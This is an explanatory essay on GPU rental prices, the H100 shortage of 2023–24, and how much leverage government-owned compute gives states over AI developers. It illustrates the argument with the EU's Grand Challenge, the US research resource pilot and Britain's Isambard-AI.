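# GPU shortages, rental prices and the bargaining value of state-owned compute

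## How computing time is priced and why a state's supply can buy concessions

Most AI developers rent at least part of the large amount of computing power they need. Governments own or rent hardware suited to AI, and they can offer developers time on it in return for conditions. They might ask a developer to let outside experts test a model for dangerous abilities, to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or to report how customers use it. A developer has little reason to accept burdensome conditions if it can rent the same computing power elsewhere at a modest price, but it may accept many if it can't find any at any price. The market has moved between these situations twice in four years, from a shortage in 2023 and early 2024 to falling prices until October 2025, and then to a second shortage in 2026.

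### Chips, sellers and state compute

An accelerator, or GPU (graphics processing unit), is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Accelerators are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, and "H100-class" covers the H100 and chips of similar ability. Nvidia has since released the H200, B200 and B300. Data-centre accelerators commonly come eight to a server, and a cluster is a set of servers on a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Computing time is sold by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one accelerator for one hour, so a single chip running all year supplies 8,760 GPU-hours.

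Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and sell all kinds of computing. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies that mainly rent out accelerators, which they usually buy with borrowed money. The two groups also trade with each other. In *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate that Microsoft spends about $200 million a month at neoclouds.

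Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, depend on suppliers that are often their rivals. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company warns in its share prospectus that the three could "prioritize their own compute needs".

State compute means accelerators that a government owns, or computing time that it pays for and allocates. A government may run its own cluster at a laboratory or university, book capacity at a commercial provider and pass the hours on, or give developers vouchers to spend at any provider they choose. When every provider is full, a government with its own cluster or a binding reservation still controls actual machines, while developers with vouchers have to wait like other customers.

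### On-demand and contract prices

The on-demand price is the hourly price of an accelerator rented without a long commitment. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) describes on-demand machines as available whenever the customer needs them, unlike spot machines, which cost less but are not always available and can be interrupted. *Spotlight* (2026) averaged the public prices of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June 2026 and found that an H100 cost $10.08 an hour on demand and $2.87 as a spot machine.

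The contract price is the hourly price under a commitment of months or years, often partly prepaid. Most spending on rented computing time is under these contracts. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI labs find capacity, divides the market by length of commitment. Rentals of under three months are often leftover capacity. Smaller labs and AI start-ups mostly sign for one to three years. The one-year price reacts first when supply tightens, because demand from larger buyers spills over into one-year contracts. The biggest labs sign for four or five years and take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

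Providers of on-demand computing usually set a price and leave it unchanged, sometimes for months, while the share of their machines in use (utilisation) rises and falls. They reprice only when nearly all the machines are busy or too many are idle, and then they change the price in one jump. SemiAnalysis therefore treats utilisation as a better running measure of demand for on-demand computing than price.

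### Why price indexes disagree

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026. The median advertised on-demand rate for that week was $3.53, or 29% more. The transaction index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so any discounts for large customers would pull it down. The advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, whether or not anyone rented at those rates. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two figures directly, since the data and time windows differ, but one would expect asking prices to be higher than prices paid.

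Another source of disagreement is the choice of sellers. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI software for scientific research, includes a check of providers' price pages in September 2026. Specialist clouds listed the H100 at about $2 to $3.50 an hour and hyperscalers at about $7 to $11. With a spread like that, an index depends heavily on how it treats the hyperscalers:

- CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method, leaves them out. It averages on-demand quotes from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces and caps each provider at a quarter of the weight.
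- The indexes behind the futures contracts in CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* also cover neoclouds only.
- SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds, and for the H100 it mixes in survey data on contract prices.

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at hyperscalers and neoclouds and excludes negotiated contracts. Its median H100 prices in November 2026 were $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved. The 66-cent gap is not a discount that any particular customer could get, because the two medians come from different pools of providers.

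The billing unit is also changing. *Agora* (2025) surveyed the pricing of six neoclouds and four hyperscalers and found a drift from flat hourly rental towards billing by the second or by the token (a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes). In *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, 吳 (2026) reported that S&P Global's new daily assessments give separate figures for on-demand and interruptible service, in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

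Better statistics would narrow these differences but not remove them, because an hour of computing is not a uniform good. A single H100 rented through an online marketplace cannot do the work of an H100 in a large, fast cluster. The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, gives its preliminary understanding of pricing in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). It says that prices form mainly in opaque two-party deals and vary sharply by provider, region and contract, and that dominant firms may obtain preferential terms. The price that matters in a negotiation is therefore the one a particular developer would face, and an index gives only a first estimate of it.

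### What a developer would give up

Suppose a government offers Q GPU-hours at a charge of s dollars each. It attaches conditions that would cost the developer K dollars to meet, in staff time, delay or lost sales. A developer that accepts pays sQ + K. A developer that refuses falls back on its outside option, the best it can do without the state. It rents equivalent hours elsewhere at m dollars each, which costs mQ, and if none are free it also bears W, the cost of waiting. Accepting is the cheaper course as long as K is no greater than

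C = Q(m − s) + W

The government's leverage is the most costly set of conditions that the developer would accept, and C is its value in money.

Suppose a government offers a thousand accelerators free for a year, in a market where anyone can rent more. The offer is 8.76 million GPU-hours, and s and W are both zero. C is $52.6 million if equivalent hours cost $6 each and $17.5 million if they cost $2, so the government can ask for three times as much for the same machines when the price is $6.

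Those two prices are only illustrations. With real ones, the answer depends on the measure:

| H100 price measure, 2026 | Dollars per GPU-hour | Value of 8.76 million free hours |
|---|---|---|
| Completed neocloud rentals, 16 October (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | $24.0 million |
| Hyperscaler spot average, June (*Spotlight*) | 2.87 | $25.1 million |
| Posted reserved median, November (Sarı) | 3.26 | $28.6 million |
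| Advertised on-demand median, mid-October (EconoTimes) | 3.53 | $30.9 million |
| Posted on-demand median, November (Sarı) | 3.92 | $34.3 million |
| Hyperscaler on-demand average, June (*Spotlight*) | 10.08 | $88.3 million |

The lower values are more accurate for this offer. Few developers that want a thousand chips for a year would rent them by the hour at a hyperscaler's list price. Most would negotiate a one-year contract instead. A ministry that valued its cluster at list prices would overestimate the worth of its offer by a factor of about three.

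An hour of state computing time may not be equivalent to a rented hour. If the state's chips are older, or jobs wait in a shared queue, a developer might need two state hours to do the work of one rented hour, in which case m should be half the rental price.

C also has an upper limit, because a developer can always do without the computing time. A company that expects each GPU-hour to bring in $3 would not rent at a market price of $6, so a free hour is worth $3 to it, and C is $26.3 million instead of $52.6 million. High prices therefore add to a government's leverage only over developers who would otherwise have paid them, and university groups and young companies often would not have.

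W is the hardest term to measure, but Anthropic's results allow a rough estimate. Forlini reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $2.07 of revenue for each dollar of compute. Suppose a developer with that ratio faces a posted price of $2 per accelerator-hour but must wait three months for its thousand accelerators. It loses 2.19 million accelerator-hours, which would have cost $4.4 million and brought in $9.1 million. W is the difference, $4.7 million, and it raises C from $17.5 million to $22.2 million.

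This estimate is crude because the ratio is an average for one very successful company, it leaves out salaries and every other cost, and some of the computing goes to training models that earn nothing until later. For a start-up that will run out of cash in four months, a three-month wait might put it out of business. But a developer may also find machines that no index covers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* draws on brokers who deal in such capacity. Each sublet shortens somebody's wait and slightly reduces W.

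### A start-up and a frontier developer

What a state can get in return for $17.5 million or $52.6 million of computing time depends on who receives it. SemiAnalysis reports that even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to find for rent in early 2026. If a start-up needs 64 chips for a year, its computing bill is $1.1 million at $2 per chip per hour and $3.4 million at $6. A thousand state accelerators would meet all the computing needs of fifteen such companies.

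This gives the state a strong position when its conditions cost little to meet. A start-up that saves $1.1 million will gladly fill in reports or publish a technical paper. But an individual company will not accept conditions that cost more than it saves. An outside audit costing a million dollars would use up nearly all of the $1.1 million saved at the lower price, and an audit does not cost less because the company is small.

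Contract pricing gives the state another advantage because sellers typically want about a quarter of the money in advance. A young company short of cash may value being spared that payment at more than its face amount.

Anthropic's bill of $5.6 billion a quarter is about $62 million a day. A free year on a thousand accelerators would cover about 20 hours of that spending if each is valued at $6 an hour, and less than seven hours at $2. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company has $70.7 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. At $6 an hour, the state's offer is worth 0.07% of that.

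These ratios understate the mismatch, because the conditions that governments care about most tend to apply to a developer's whole business. Testing before release, or a duty to hold back a risky model, costs a company in proportion to its sales, not to the hours it received from the state. A condition that cost Anthropic half of one per cent of one quarter's revenue would come to $58 million, which is more than the free year is worth at $6.

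To supply even a tenth of Anthropic's second-quarter computing, priced at $2 per accelerator-hour, a government would need to keep about 128,000 accelerators running around the clock. Below roughly that scale, state compute can influence what start-ups and researchers do but will hardly affect a frontier developer's decisions, however tight the market. A larger supply would also have an advantage not reflected in its price, because the government, unlike Amazon or Google, does not sell a competing model.

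Governments can also try to lower m and W. The CFTC notes that America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics can get computing time. If that succeeds, m and W fall for the developers over whom the state has most leverage, which leaves them better off but means the state can ask less of them.

### Rationing, and what the state gives up

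A market is rationed when buyers willing to pay the posted price still cannot get accelerators, and oversupplied when accelerators stand idle at the going price. Because on-demand sellers rarely change their prices, a market can move from one condition to the other with little change in the figures officials are likely to look up. SemiAnalysis's composite H100 price stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March 2026, although on-demand capacity sold out in February and the typical range for a one-year contract rose from $1.50–2.05 to $2.00–2.70 over the same months. Anyone who put the composite price into the formula and left W at zero would have seen no change in leverage while it was rising fast.

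The way an index is built can add to the lag. CF Benchmarks' draft rules exclude a provider from the calculation if its average quote moves by more than 33% from its last accepted value, and readmit it only when its quote is within 30% of the median of the rest. The rule is meant to catch faulty data, but in a shortage it would also exclude the first seller to raise its price by half until others had followed. Stock levels are a useful but noisy supplement. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings in early November 2026, but some of the rest had unknown status and may have been available.

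Scarcity also makes the state's gift more expensive to the state, although its accounts will not show this. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) estimates that owning and housing a $285,000 eight-GPU server, with the cost spread over five years, comes to $2.40 per busy GPU-hour, or between $1.90 and $3.40 depending on how much of the time the chips are in use. On those assumptions, a thousand accelerators cost about $15 million a year before electricity, whether chips are scarce or plentiful. But the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same hours, rises in a shortage. A government that could have rented out those accelerators gives up $17.5 million a year when the market price is $2 per GPU-hour and $52.6 million when it is $6.

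Those sums equal the developer's gain because, when W is zero, the state forgoes exactly Q(m − s). It could therefore sell the hours, pay the developer the proceeds in cash and obtain the same conditions. Computing time is better than cash only when W is positive, meaning that money cannot buy machines promptly. Even then the advantage is smaller than it looks, because bidders in an auction of scarce hours would add the cost of their own waiting to their offers. Trading compute for conditions is therefore justified only if the conditions are worth more to the public than the highest bid.

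Many governments could not hold such an auction anyway, because they bought their machines for research. If they give a developer time on those machines, scientists lose it. The system described in *AquiLLM* ran without cloud charges on an allocation from ACCESS, a publicly funded American programme that shares out research computing. The paper still describes the allocation as finite and not free. In a shortage, a research group that loses its place to a developer has to look for capacity in the same full data centres that the developer was trying to avoid, usually with less money.

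## The H100 shortage of 2023 and early 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia's H100 reached the market a few months later. By then many companies wanted to train their own language models, and investors were eager to fund them. Generative-AI start-ups raised more than five times as much in the first half of 2023 as in all of 2022 (AIwire, 2023). Cloud companies had not expected the surge in demand. According to *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, some ordered extra chips too late, and Microsoft was rationing accelerators internally.

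In August 2023, after talking to cloud executives and founders, Pascal estimated demand at about 432,000 H100s, worth some $15 billion (*Nvidia H100 GPUs*, 2023). Pascal called the inputs guesses, and the total counts some chips twice, once for a cloud company and once for the customer who would rent them. Supply was also growing fast. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Nvidia sold nearly half a million H100s and older A100s in a single quarter of 2023 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*). Some buyers still had to wait most of a year.

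### Why supply could not keep up

Memory and packaging held up production of the H100. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had plenty of capacity for making the processors themselves. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) reported in *AI Capacity Constraints* that TSMC was using less than 70% of the relevant production lines because sales of computers and phones were weak. Nvidia ordered silicon wafers well before it could use them, and TSMC stored them almost finished.

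An H100 does arithmetic so quickly that ordinary memory could not feed it data fast enough, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips with wiring running vertically through them. Each stack has a connection 1,024 bits wide, 16 times the width of a standard memory module's, and an H100 needs five stacks. In mid-2023 the Korean company SK Hynix had over 95% of the market for HBM3, the version in most H100s. Samsung expected to start shipping HBM3 later that year and Micron was further behind, so Nvidia had almost no other supplier.

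Packaging was the tighter constraint. The processor and its memory have to sit very close together, with more connections between them than a circuit board can hold. TSMC mounts them side by side on a thin sheet of silicon that carries the wiring, then fixes the sheet to a base, a process it calls CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). AI chips already took up most CoWoS capacity before the boom, so the slump in phones freed very little of it. Patel and colleagues found that demand had absorbed all the slack by the first quarter of 2023.

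TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, gave the same explanation in September, blaming a sudden threefold increase in demand for CoWoS (TrendForce, *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years*, 2023). TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*, and expected the shortage to last around 18 months. It had opened a new packaging plant in June with floor space for perhaps a million wafers a year, but still had to equip it. *AI Expansion Supply Chain Analysis* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes TSMC's rush orders to equipment makers.

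Each order also took months to fill. In The Inside View's *Dylan Patel on the Deep Learning Supply Chain*, Patel, chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, estimated that new chips took at least three months to come back from TSMC and four to six months to be running in a data centre. Some of that time goes on testing. Patel and Nishball advise providers to run a finished cluster hot for three to four weeks, to find the parts that fail early, and then allow two more weeks for installation. Pascal thought a start-up ordering 5,000 accelerators in August 2023 might get 2,000 to 4,000 of them after four or five months and the rest after about six.

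### Waiting times and purchase prices

Those estimates assume that work on the order begins at once, but in 2023 most buyers had to queue first. The investment bank UBS put the wait for an H100 at 8 to 11 months at its peak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. Buying from an ordinary server maker was no faster. Dell's Taiwan manager says in TrendForce's *Dell Taiwan Highlights Significant Improvement in GPU Supply Times* (2024) that the company's deliveries there were taking about 40 weeks at the end of 2023, and some competitors' up to 52.

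An H100 on a plug-in card cost about $30,000 in August 2023, but most buyers wanted the faster version, which came in servers of four or eight. Pascal reported $300,000 to $380,000 for an eight-GPU server from an independent maker and $460,000 for Nvidia's own, including $100,000 of compulsory support. That is $37,500 to $57,500 per GPU. A government buying a thousand GPUs would have paid $37.5 million to $57.5 million for servers alone, excluding the building and the network to connect them. Part of the price was a scarcity premium, since SemiAnalysis recalls that the shortage let server makers widen their margins sharply.

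### Rental prices

SemiAnalysis has two H100 price series that go back to the shortage. One is the composite index, which leans towards hyperscalers' prices, and the other gives the middle half of prices for a one-year contract. The last column of the table below uses the contract price to value the previous section's offer of a thousand accelerators free for a year.

| Period | Composite index, $ per GPU-hour | One-year contract, $ per GPU-hour | Value of 8.76 million free hours at the contract midpoint |
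|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | none | 2.70–3.40 | $26.7 million |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 | $26.1 million |
| First quarter of 2024 | 5.78 | 2.50–3.10 | $24.5 million |

The ranges are probably for one-year contracts rather than on-demand rentals, because the same series has midpoints of $1.70 for October 2025 and $2.35 for March 2026, which exactly match the one-year contract prices that SemiAnalysis reports elsewhere. Its first separate on-demand price is $3.90, for the second quarter of 2024.

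At the composite price of late 2023, the free year would have been worth $58 million, more than twice its value at the contract price. Neither figure includes the cost of waiting. The contract price fell slightly during 2023, although the queues remained long. A contract at $3 an hour was a bargain, but companies without a contract often could not get one at any price they could afford.

In *$2 H100s*, Cheah recalls much higher prices. Rents started at about $4.70 an hour, rose above $8 and fell to about $2.85 by the start of 2024. At the peak, sellers wanted $4 or more an hour even from customers who committed for three to five years. Pascal's account fits the SemiAnalysis range better. In it, start-ups signed three-year contracts for $10 million to $50 million and got a few hundred to a few thousand accelerators. At $4 an hour, $50 million would rent only about 480 for three years. Perhaps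 both are right, and small buyers in a hurry paid far more than established customers for the same chip. In that case, the start-ups with the least money also had the most to gain from free GPU time.

### How Nvidia chose its customers

Nvidia could have raised its prices until demand fell to match supply. Pascal believed it was doing this to some extent. Patel thought it was instead simply telling customers that their allocation was used up and they could buy more next quarter. Patel expected Nvidia to sell about 400,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2023, with perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 going to Meta and as many to OpenAI through Microsoft, though both would have taken more.

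Spreading the chips around made commercial sense for Nvidia, which did not want to depend on a few giant buyers. Patel's example was Inflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia that announced in June 2023 that it had acquired 22,000 H100s. He argued that Nvidia was better off diverting 5,000 each from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to create another long-term customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to "allocate fairly". But *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply* (Robison, 2024) reports that Huang also said the cloud providers, which made up 40% of Nvidia's data-centre business, knew their quantities and delivery times in advance. Smaller buyers could not plan with that certainty.

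Newer clouds benefited from the shortage. Pascal estimated that CoreWeave had taken bookings for 35,000 to 40,000 H100s by August 2023, against about 25,000 at Google's cloud. In VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley*, CoreWeave says that leading AI labs had been using its H100s since April and that Google and Amazon would not have theirs ready until the fourth quarter. CoreWeave had an interest in saying so, and both rivals had announced limited previews by May. Nvidia had invested in CoreWeave, which, unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, was not developing AI chips to compete with Nvidia's. Pascal speculated that this was why Nvidia favoured CoreWeave.

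A cloud company could also get more chips by bringing Nvidia a start-up that Nvidia liked. Nvidia would often supply the chips for that customer on top of the cloud's normal allocation. Famous names and well-connected founders therefore had an advantage even when they rented from a cloud company.

Nvidia also gave larger allocations to buyers who placed bigger orders, paid more up front and looked unlikely to default. Cloud companies passed the same terms on to their customers. Cheah recalls demands for 50% to 100% of the price of a three-to-five-year contract in advance. On those terms, a start-up renting 64 accelerators for three years at $4 an hour each would have owed $6.7 million, with at least $3.4 million due before it could run anything. Many companies also ordered chips before they needed them because they feared finding none later, which made the queue longer for everyone.

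### Investors with their own clusters

Some venture capital firms responded by securing accelerators themselves. Deccan Herald's *The desperate hunt for AI boom’s most indispensable prize* describes an August 2023 deal with Oracle that let Index Ventures give its youngest companies free time on H100s and A100s. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross built Andromeda, a cluster of several thousand accelerators, for the start-ups they had backed. By late 2023 its small team was fielding bids and offers like a trading desk, according to Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs*. Andreessen Horowitz also rented H100s to its companies and planned to expand to more than 20,000 accelerators, according to Clark's *Andreessen Horowitz Is Building a Stash of More Than 20,000 GPUs*.

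According to Patel and Nishball, the investors let start-ups use 512 or 1,000 accelerators for a short period, at well below a neocloud's price, in exchange for shares. This is the closest private equivalent to a government offering compute in return for safety testing or openness. It suggests that young companies would give up something valuable for computing time, since founders are reluctant to part with shares. It is hard to tell how much of the equity was given for the compute, because the same investors also provided cash and contacts. They also competed with any government making a similar offer.

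### Who had a weak outside option

Most of the supply went to a handful of companies. Omdia expected Microsoft and Meta to receive more than 150,000 H100s each by the end of 2023, three times as many as Google, Amazon or Oracle, according to SiliconANGLE's *Demand for AI sparks increase in data center server spending* (2023). DIGITIMES (2023) forecast that Microsoft would take 76,000 high-end AI servers that year, or 44.2% of the world total, and that the next four buyers would take 72,000 combined. That would leave about 24,000 servers, or 14%, for everybody else, although the cloud companies rented part of their share to smaller customers.

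Even companies with priority access to H100s ran short. Patel and colleagues reported that OpenAI had to delay models that could handle images and longer texts. A government could have done little to help. If OpenAI was getting 30,000 to 40,000 H100s in a quarter, as Patel supposed, a thousand state-owned accelerators would have added about 3% to one quarter's supply. OpenAI was unlikely to accept a burdensome condition for so small an increase when it already had the backing of the world's largest buyer of AI servers.

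Start-ups without such a partner struggled to get GPUs. Cloud providers either didn't answer Hebbia, which makes office software, or put it on a four-month waiting list, and its engineers ended up running a server in a closet. Index Ventures saw its companies wait up to nine months. Eric Jonas, who had already struggled to get accelerators for research, left the University of Chicago in June 2023 to found a drug-discovery company. He needed 64 accelerators for six hours at a time. Even at SemiAnalysis's composite price for late 2023, one session would have cost only about $2,500, but there was "literally no capacity". Another start-up, Docugami, eventually got its computing time from the American government's ACCESS programme.

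Established companies that came late to AI also had trouble getting GPUs. Neoclouds told Pascal that large firms were starting to approach them because the firms' usual cloud provider had no GPUs left. But these firms had money, and few would fail if an AI project started six months late, whereas a start-up short of cash might.

Some people waiting for H100s had alternatives. Google said it could meet nearly all its customers' demand with TPUs, its own AI chips, although customers had to adapt their software to use them. TechInsights' *Cloud Accelerators Are Abundant; Just One GPU is in Scarce Supply* describes an undated test that checked Amazon's cloud every hour for a week and found most accelerators widely available but H100s scarce. Older chips were often enough for running or adjusting a small model. A100s could also train large models, but each was less than half as fast as an H100.

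The developers with the weakest outside options were therefore young companies and university groups that needed dozens or hundreds of H100s together and had no backing from a large cloud company or an investor with a good supply of GPUs. A government with a few hundred spare accelerators could have asked these developers for a lot in return for access.

A government would have needed to have H100s already. One that joined the queue in August 2023 and waited 8 to 11 months would have received its chips between April and July 2024, after the shortage had begun to ease. By February 2024, UBS put the wait at three to four months, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) reported that some large buyers were reselling H100s. By April, Dell was delivering in Taiwan within 8 to 12 weeks.

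## What governments held and asked for during the shortage

When the shortage began, the EU already had two of the world's largest supercomputers running on accelerators. The United States had even faster machines, but it had built them for science and turned to companies for much of the computing it offered AI researchers. Britain had fewer than 1,000 A100s for all its researchers, according to an independent review of March 2023 quoted by DIGIT. It had to order a new machine during the shortage.

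### The case for public compute

All three governments wanted to help people who could not afford accelerators, not to bargain with frontier developers. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025), a Lawfare article, bases the case for public compute on public goods such as scientific knowledge, which anyone can use without leaving less for others. People who produce such goods can't charge most of those who benefit, so they need outside money. Universities rely on grants for this reason. Their research increasingly needs AI chips, and few of them can afford enough.

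*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) argues that research without a commercial sponsor, including some work on AI safety, may not happen unless the state supplies the machines. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for the paper. Academics also move to companies that have chips, so fewer independent people remain to check what those companies build.

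Nagar and Eaves think the existing American public computing programmes are far too small, and they question whether Europe should give public computing time to companies as well as researchers. Davies and Vipra worry that a company will train a model on a public machine and keep all the profit, while the money spent on chips goes to suppliers that already dominate the market. Governments can also buy machines that are poorly suited to AI, such as Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer, which has no GPUs. And if developers learn to train good models with much less computing, as the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have done, a large public cluster may be a bad investment.

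Davies and Vipra address the first worry by proposing to attach conditions to the use of public compute. Users might have to publish their findings, share trained models and perhaps submit to safety testing, but they could still sell products. Most governments were exploring such terms, most commonly open publication and particular licences. Few asked for equity or a share of profits.

Requiring a university group to publish is a weak use of leverage, because academics want to publish anyway. In the formula for C, K is then close to zero, and the state gains little from the condition. Requiring publication from a company that would rather keep its model secret is a better test of the state's leverage.

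### The EU's Large AI Grand Challenge

In November 2023, AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project, launched the Large AI Grand Challenge with the European Commission and EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers. According to AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, up to four winners would each receive €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours to use within 12 months on either LUMI in Finland or Leonardo in Italy. Only small and medium-sized companies established in the EU and experienced with large models could enter, and only for civil projects. Consortia were ineligible.

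Each winner had to train a language model with at least 30 billion parameters from scratch (EuroCC Portugal, *Do you work with large scale AI models*). CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* says the companies would "have to" release the model under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, while LUMI's announcement of the winners says they were "expected to". Either way the condition was light, because a company could keep its model private if it published its findings, and one that released its model could still stop competitors from using it commercially.

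The organisers received 94 proposals and in June 2024 named four winners: Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde and Textgain. EuroHPC later found another 800,000 hours on a third supercomputer for Multiverse Computing, which had come fifth.

This valuation of the offer sets Q at 2 million hours and s at zero. The market price m must be adjusted because neither machine has H100s. Leonardo uses A100s, and OpenEuroLLM (2025), another project with time on LUMI, notes that LUMI uses chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. If two hours on either machine do the work of one H100-hour, which probably overstates the machines' performance, m is half the H100 price. The table leaves W at zero.

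| H100 price measure | Dollars per H100-hour | Value of one winner's 2 million hours | Value of all 8 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract midpoint, first quarter of 2024 | 2.80 | $2.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Composite index, first quarter of 2024 | 5.78 | $5.8 million | $23.1 million |
| One-year contract midpoint, October 2025 | 1.70 | $1.7 million | $6.8 million |

The top row most fairly shows what applicants faced. Two million hours is what 228 chips provide in a year, enough to warrant a contract. Including the cash prize, worth roughly $270,000, the state offered each winner about $3.1 million. In total, it spent about $12 million in cash and computing time for four models or sets of research findings.

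That is a lot to give for a promise to publish, but the EU was also supporting the creation of the models. A small company that would never have spent $2.8 million on training values the hours below their market price, so C may have been well below $3.1 million, but it was probably still far above the cost of writing a paper. The EU received more than 23 proposals for each place, though some companies may have applied twice, once for each machine. It could probably have required open models and still filled all four places.

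Tilde, a Latvian translation company, gave more than the rules required by releasing its 30-billion-parameter model under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use by anyone who gives credit. In February 2026 it also put the model into its own translation product. Releasing a model openly may cost very little for a business that sells a service built around it, and the publicity may even make the release profitable.

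Getting state-owned computing time also involved a wait. According to Tilde's timeline, the company won in June 2024, gained access to LUMI in September, began training in March 2025 and released the model in September 2025. Tilde gained access ten months after the competition launched, a wait similar to the 8 to 11 months that buyers faced for H100s at the peak of the shortage.

The EU asked for more in a second competition, launched in February 2026. CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* describes a single prize for a model of at least 400 billion parameters. The model must have open weights and comply with the EU's AI Act, and the lead company must be under EU control. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. Chips were scarce again by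 then, but the stricter terms can't be attributed to scarcity alone, since the task was also much larger.

### The American pilot and its donors

President Biden ordered the National AI Research Resource pilot in October 2023, and it opened in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research. A bill in Congress would have made the resource permanent, but it included no money for chips.

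The government contributed $30 million to the pilot and private companies contributed $80 million, according to Davies and Vipra. Nagar and Eaves count 26 corporate and non-profit partners. Microsoft and Nvidia gave cloud credits and other resources, and the Department of Energy gave time on its supercomputers. Researchers, teachers, students, non-profits and some small businesses could apply. Nagar and Eaves estimate that the pilot provided computing power equal to about 5,000 H100s in total.

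The donations made a large difference. At early 2024 contract prices, $30 million would have rented about 1,200 H100s for a year, with nothing left for staff, data or training. Few public programmes could have grown so quickly on their own budgets during a shortage.

But the donations also limited what the government could demand, because companies that officials might have wanted to influence were providing almost three-quarters of the programme's resources. The government could set terms for the professors and students who used the pilot. Davies and Vipra describe an emphasis on open science, though the details of how to apply it were still unsettled in February 2025. The government could not impose terms on the donors in the same way, because they could give less next time. It also could not plausibly have offered Microsoft's donated credits to OpenAI in exchange for safety testing, since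 Microsoft was already OpenAI's supplier.

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) cites a further complaint from Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute that the largest technology companies were among the pilot's main beneficiaries. A student who learns on a company's cloud with free credits may well become its customer later.

### Britain's order for Isambard-AI

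Britain chose to own its machines. In March 2023 the government set aside £100 million for an AI Research Resource, and by August the press was reporting talks with Nvidia over as many as 5,000 GPUs. DIGIT reported that one official thought £100 million was far too little. In November, at the opening of its AI Safety Summit, the government tripled the sum to £300 million. According to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, £225 million of this was for Isambard-AI in Bristol, and researchers would be able to use the machines from summer 2024.

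*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) reports that in early July 2023 officials asked supercomputing centres whether any could house a large AI machine within 12 months, much faster than usual. The University of Bristol had a site with 5 megawatts of power because it was already building another computer there. It proposed 3,000 GPUs, and the government told it to go as large as the power supply allowed. In mid-October the university awarded the contract to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which fitted 5,448 Nvidia GH200s within that supply. Each GH200 combines an H100 GPU with an ordinary processor.

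Britain does not seem to have paid a large premium for ordering during the shortage. The £225 million comes to about £41,000 per chip, or $50,000 at the exchange rate then, and covers the data centre and cooling as well as the computers. Private buyers in August 2023 were paying $37,500 to $57,500 per GPU for servers alone. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the full cost, including power and staff, at over £300 million for five to six years of service. If every chip ran all the time, that would be about £1.05 to £1.26 per chip per hour, roughly half the contract price of an H100 in late 2023.

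Bristol opened its full machine on 17 July 2025, 21 months after ordering it, according to University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. The first regular users followed in August, according to University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. HPE had delivered a first batch of 168 chips in March 2024, five months after the contract, and the rest were due by the end of that year.

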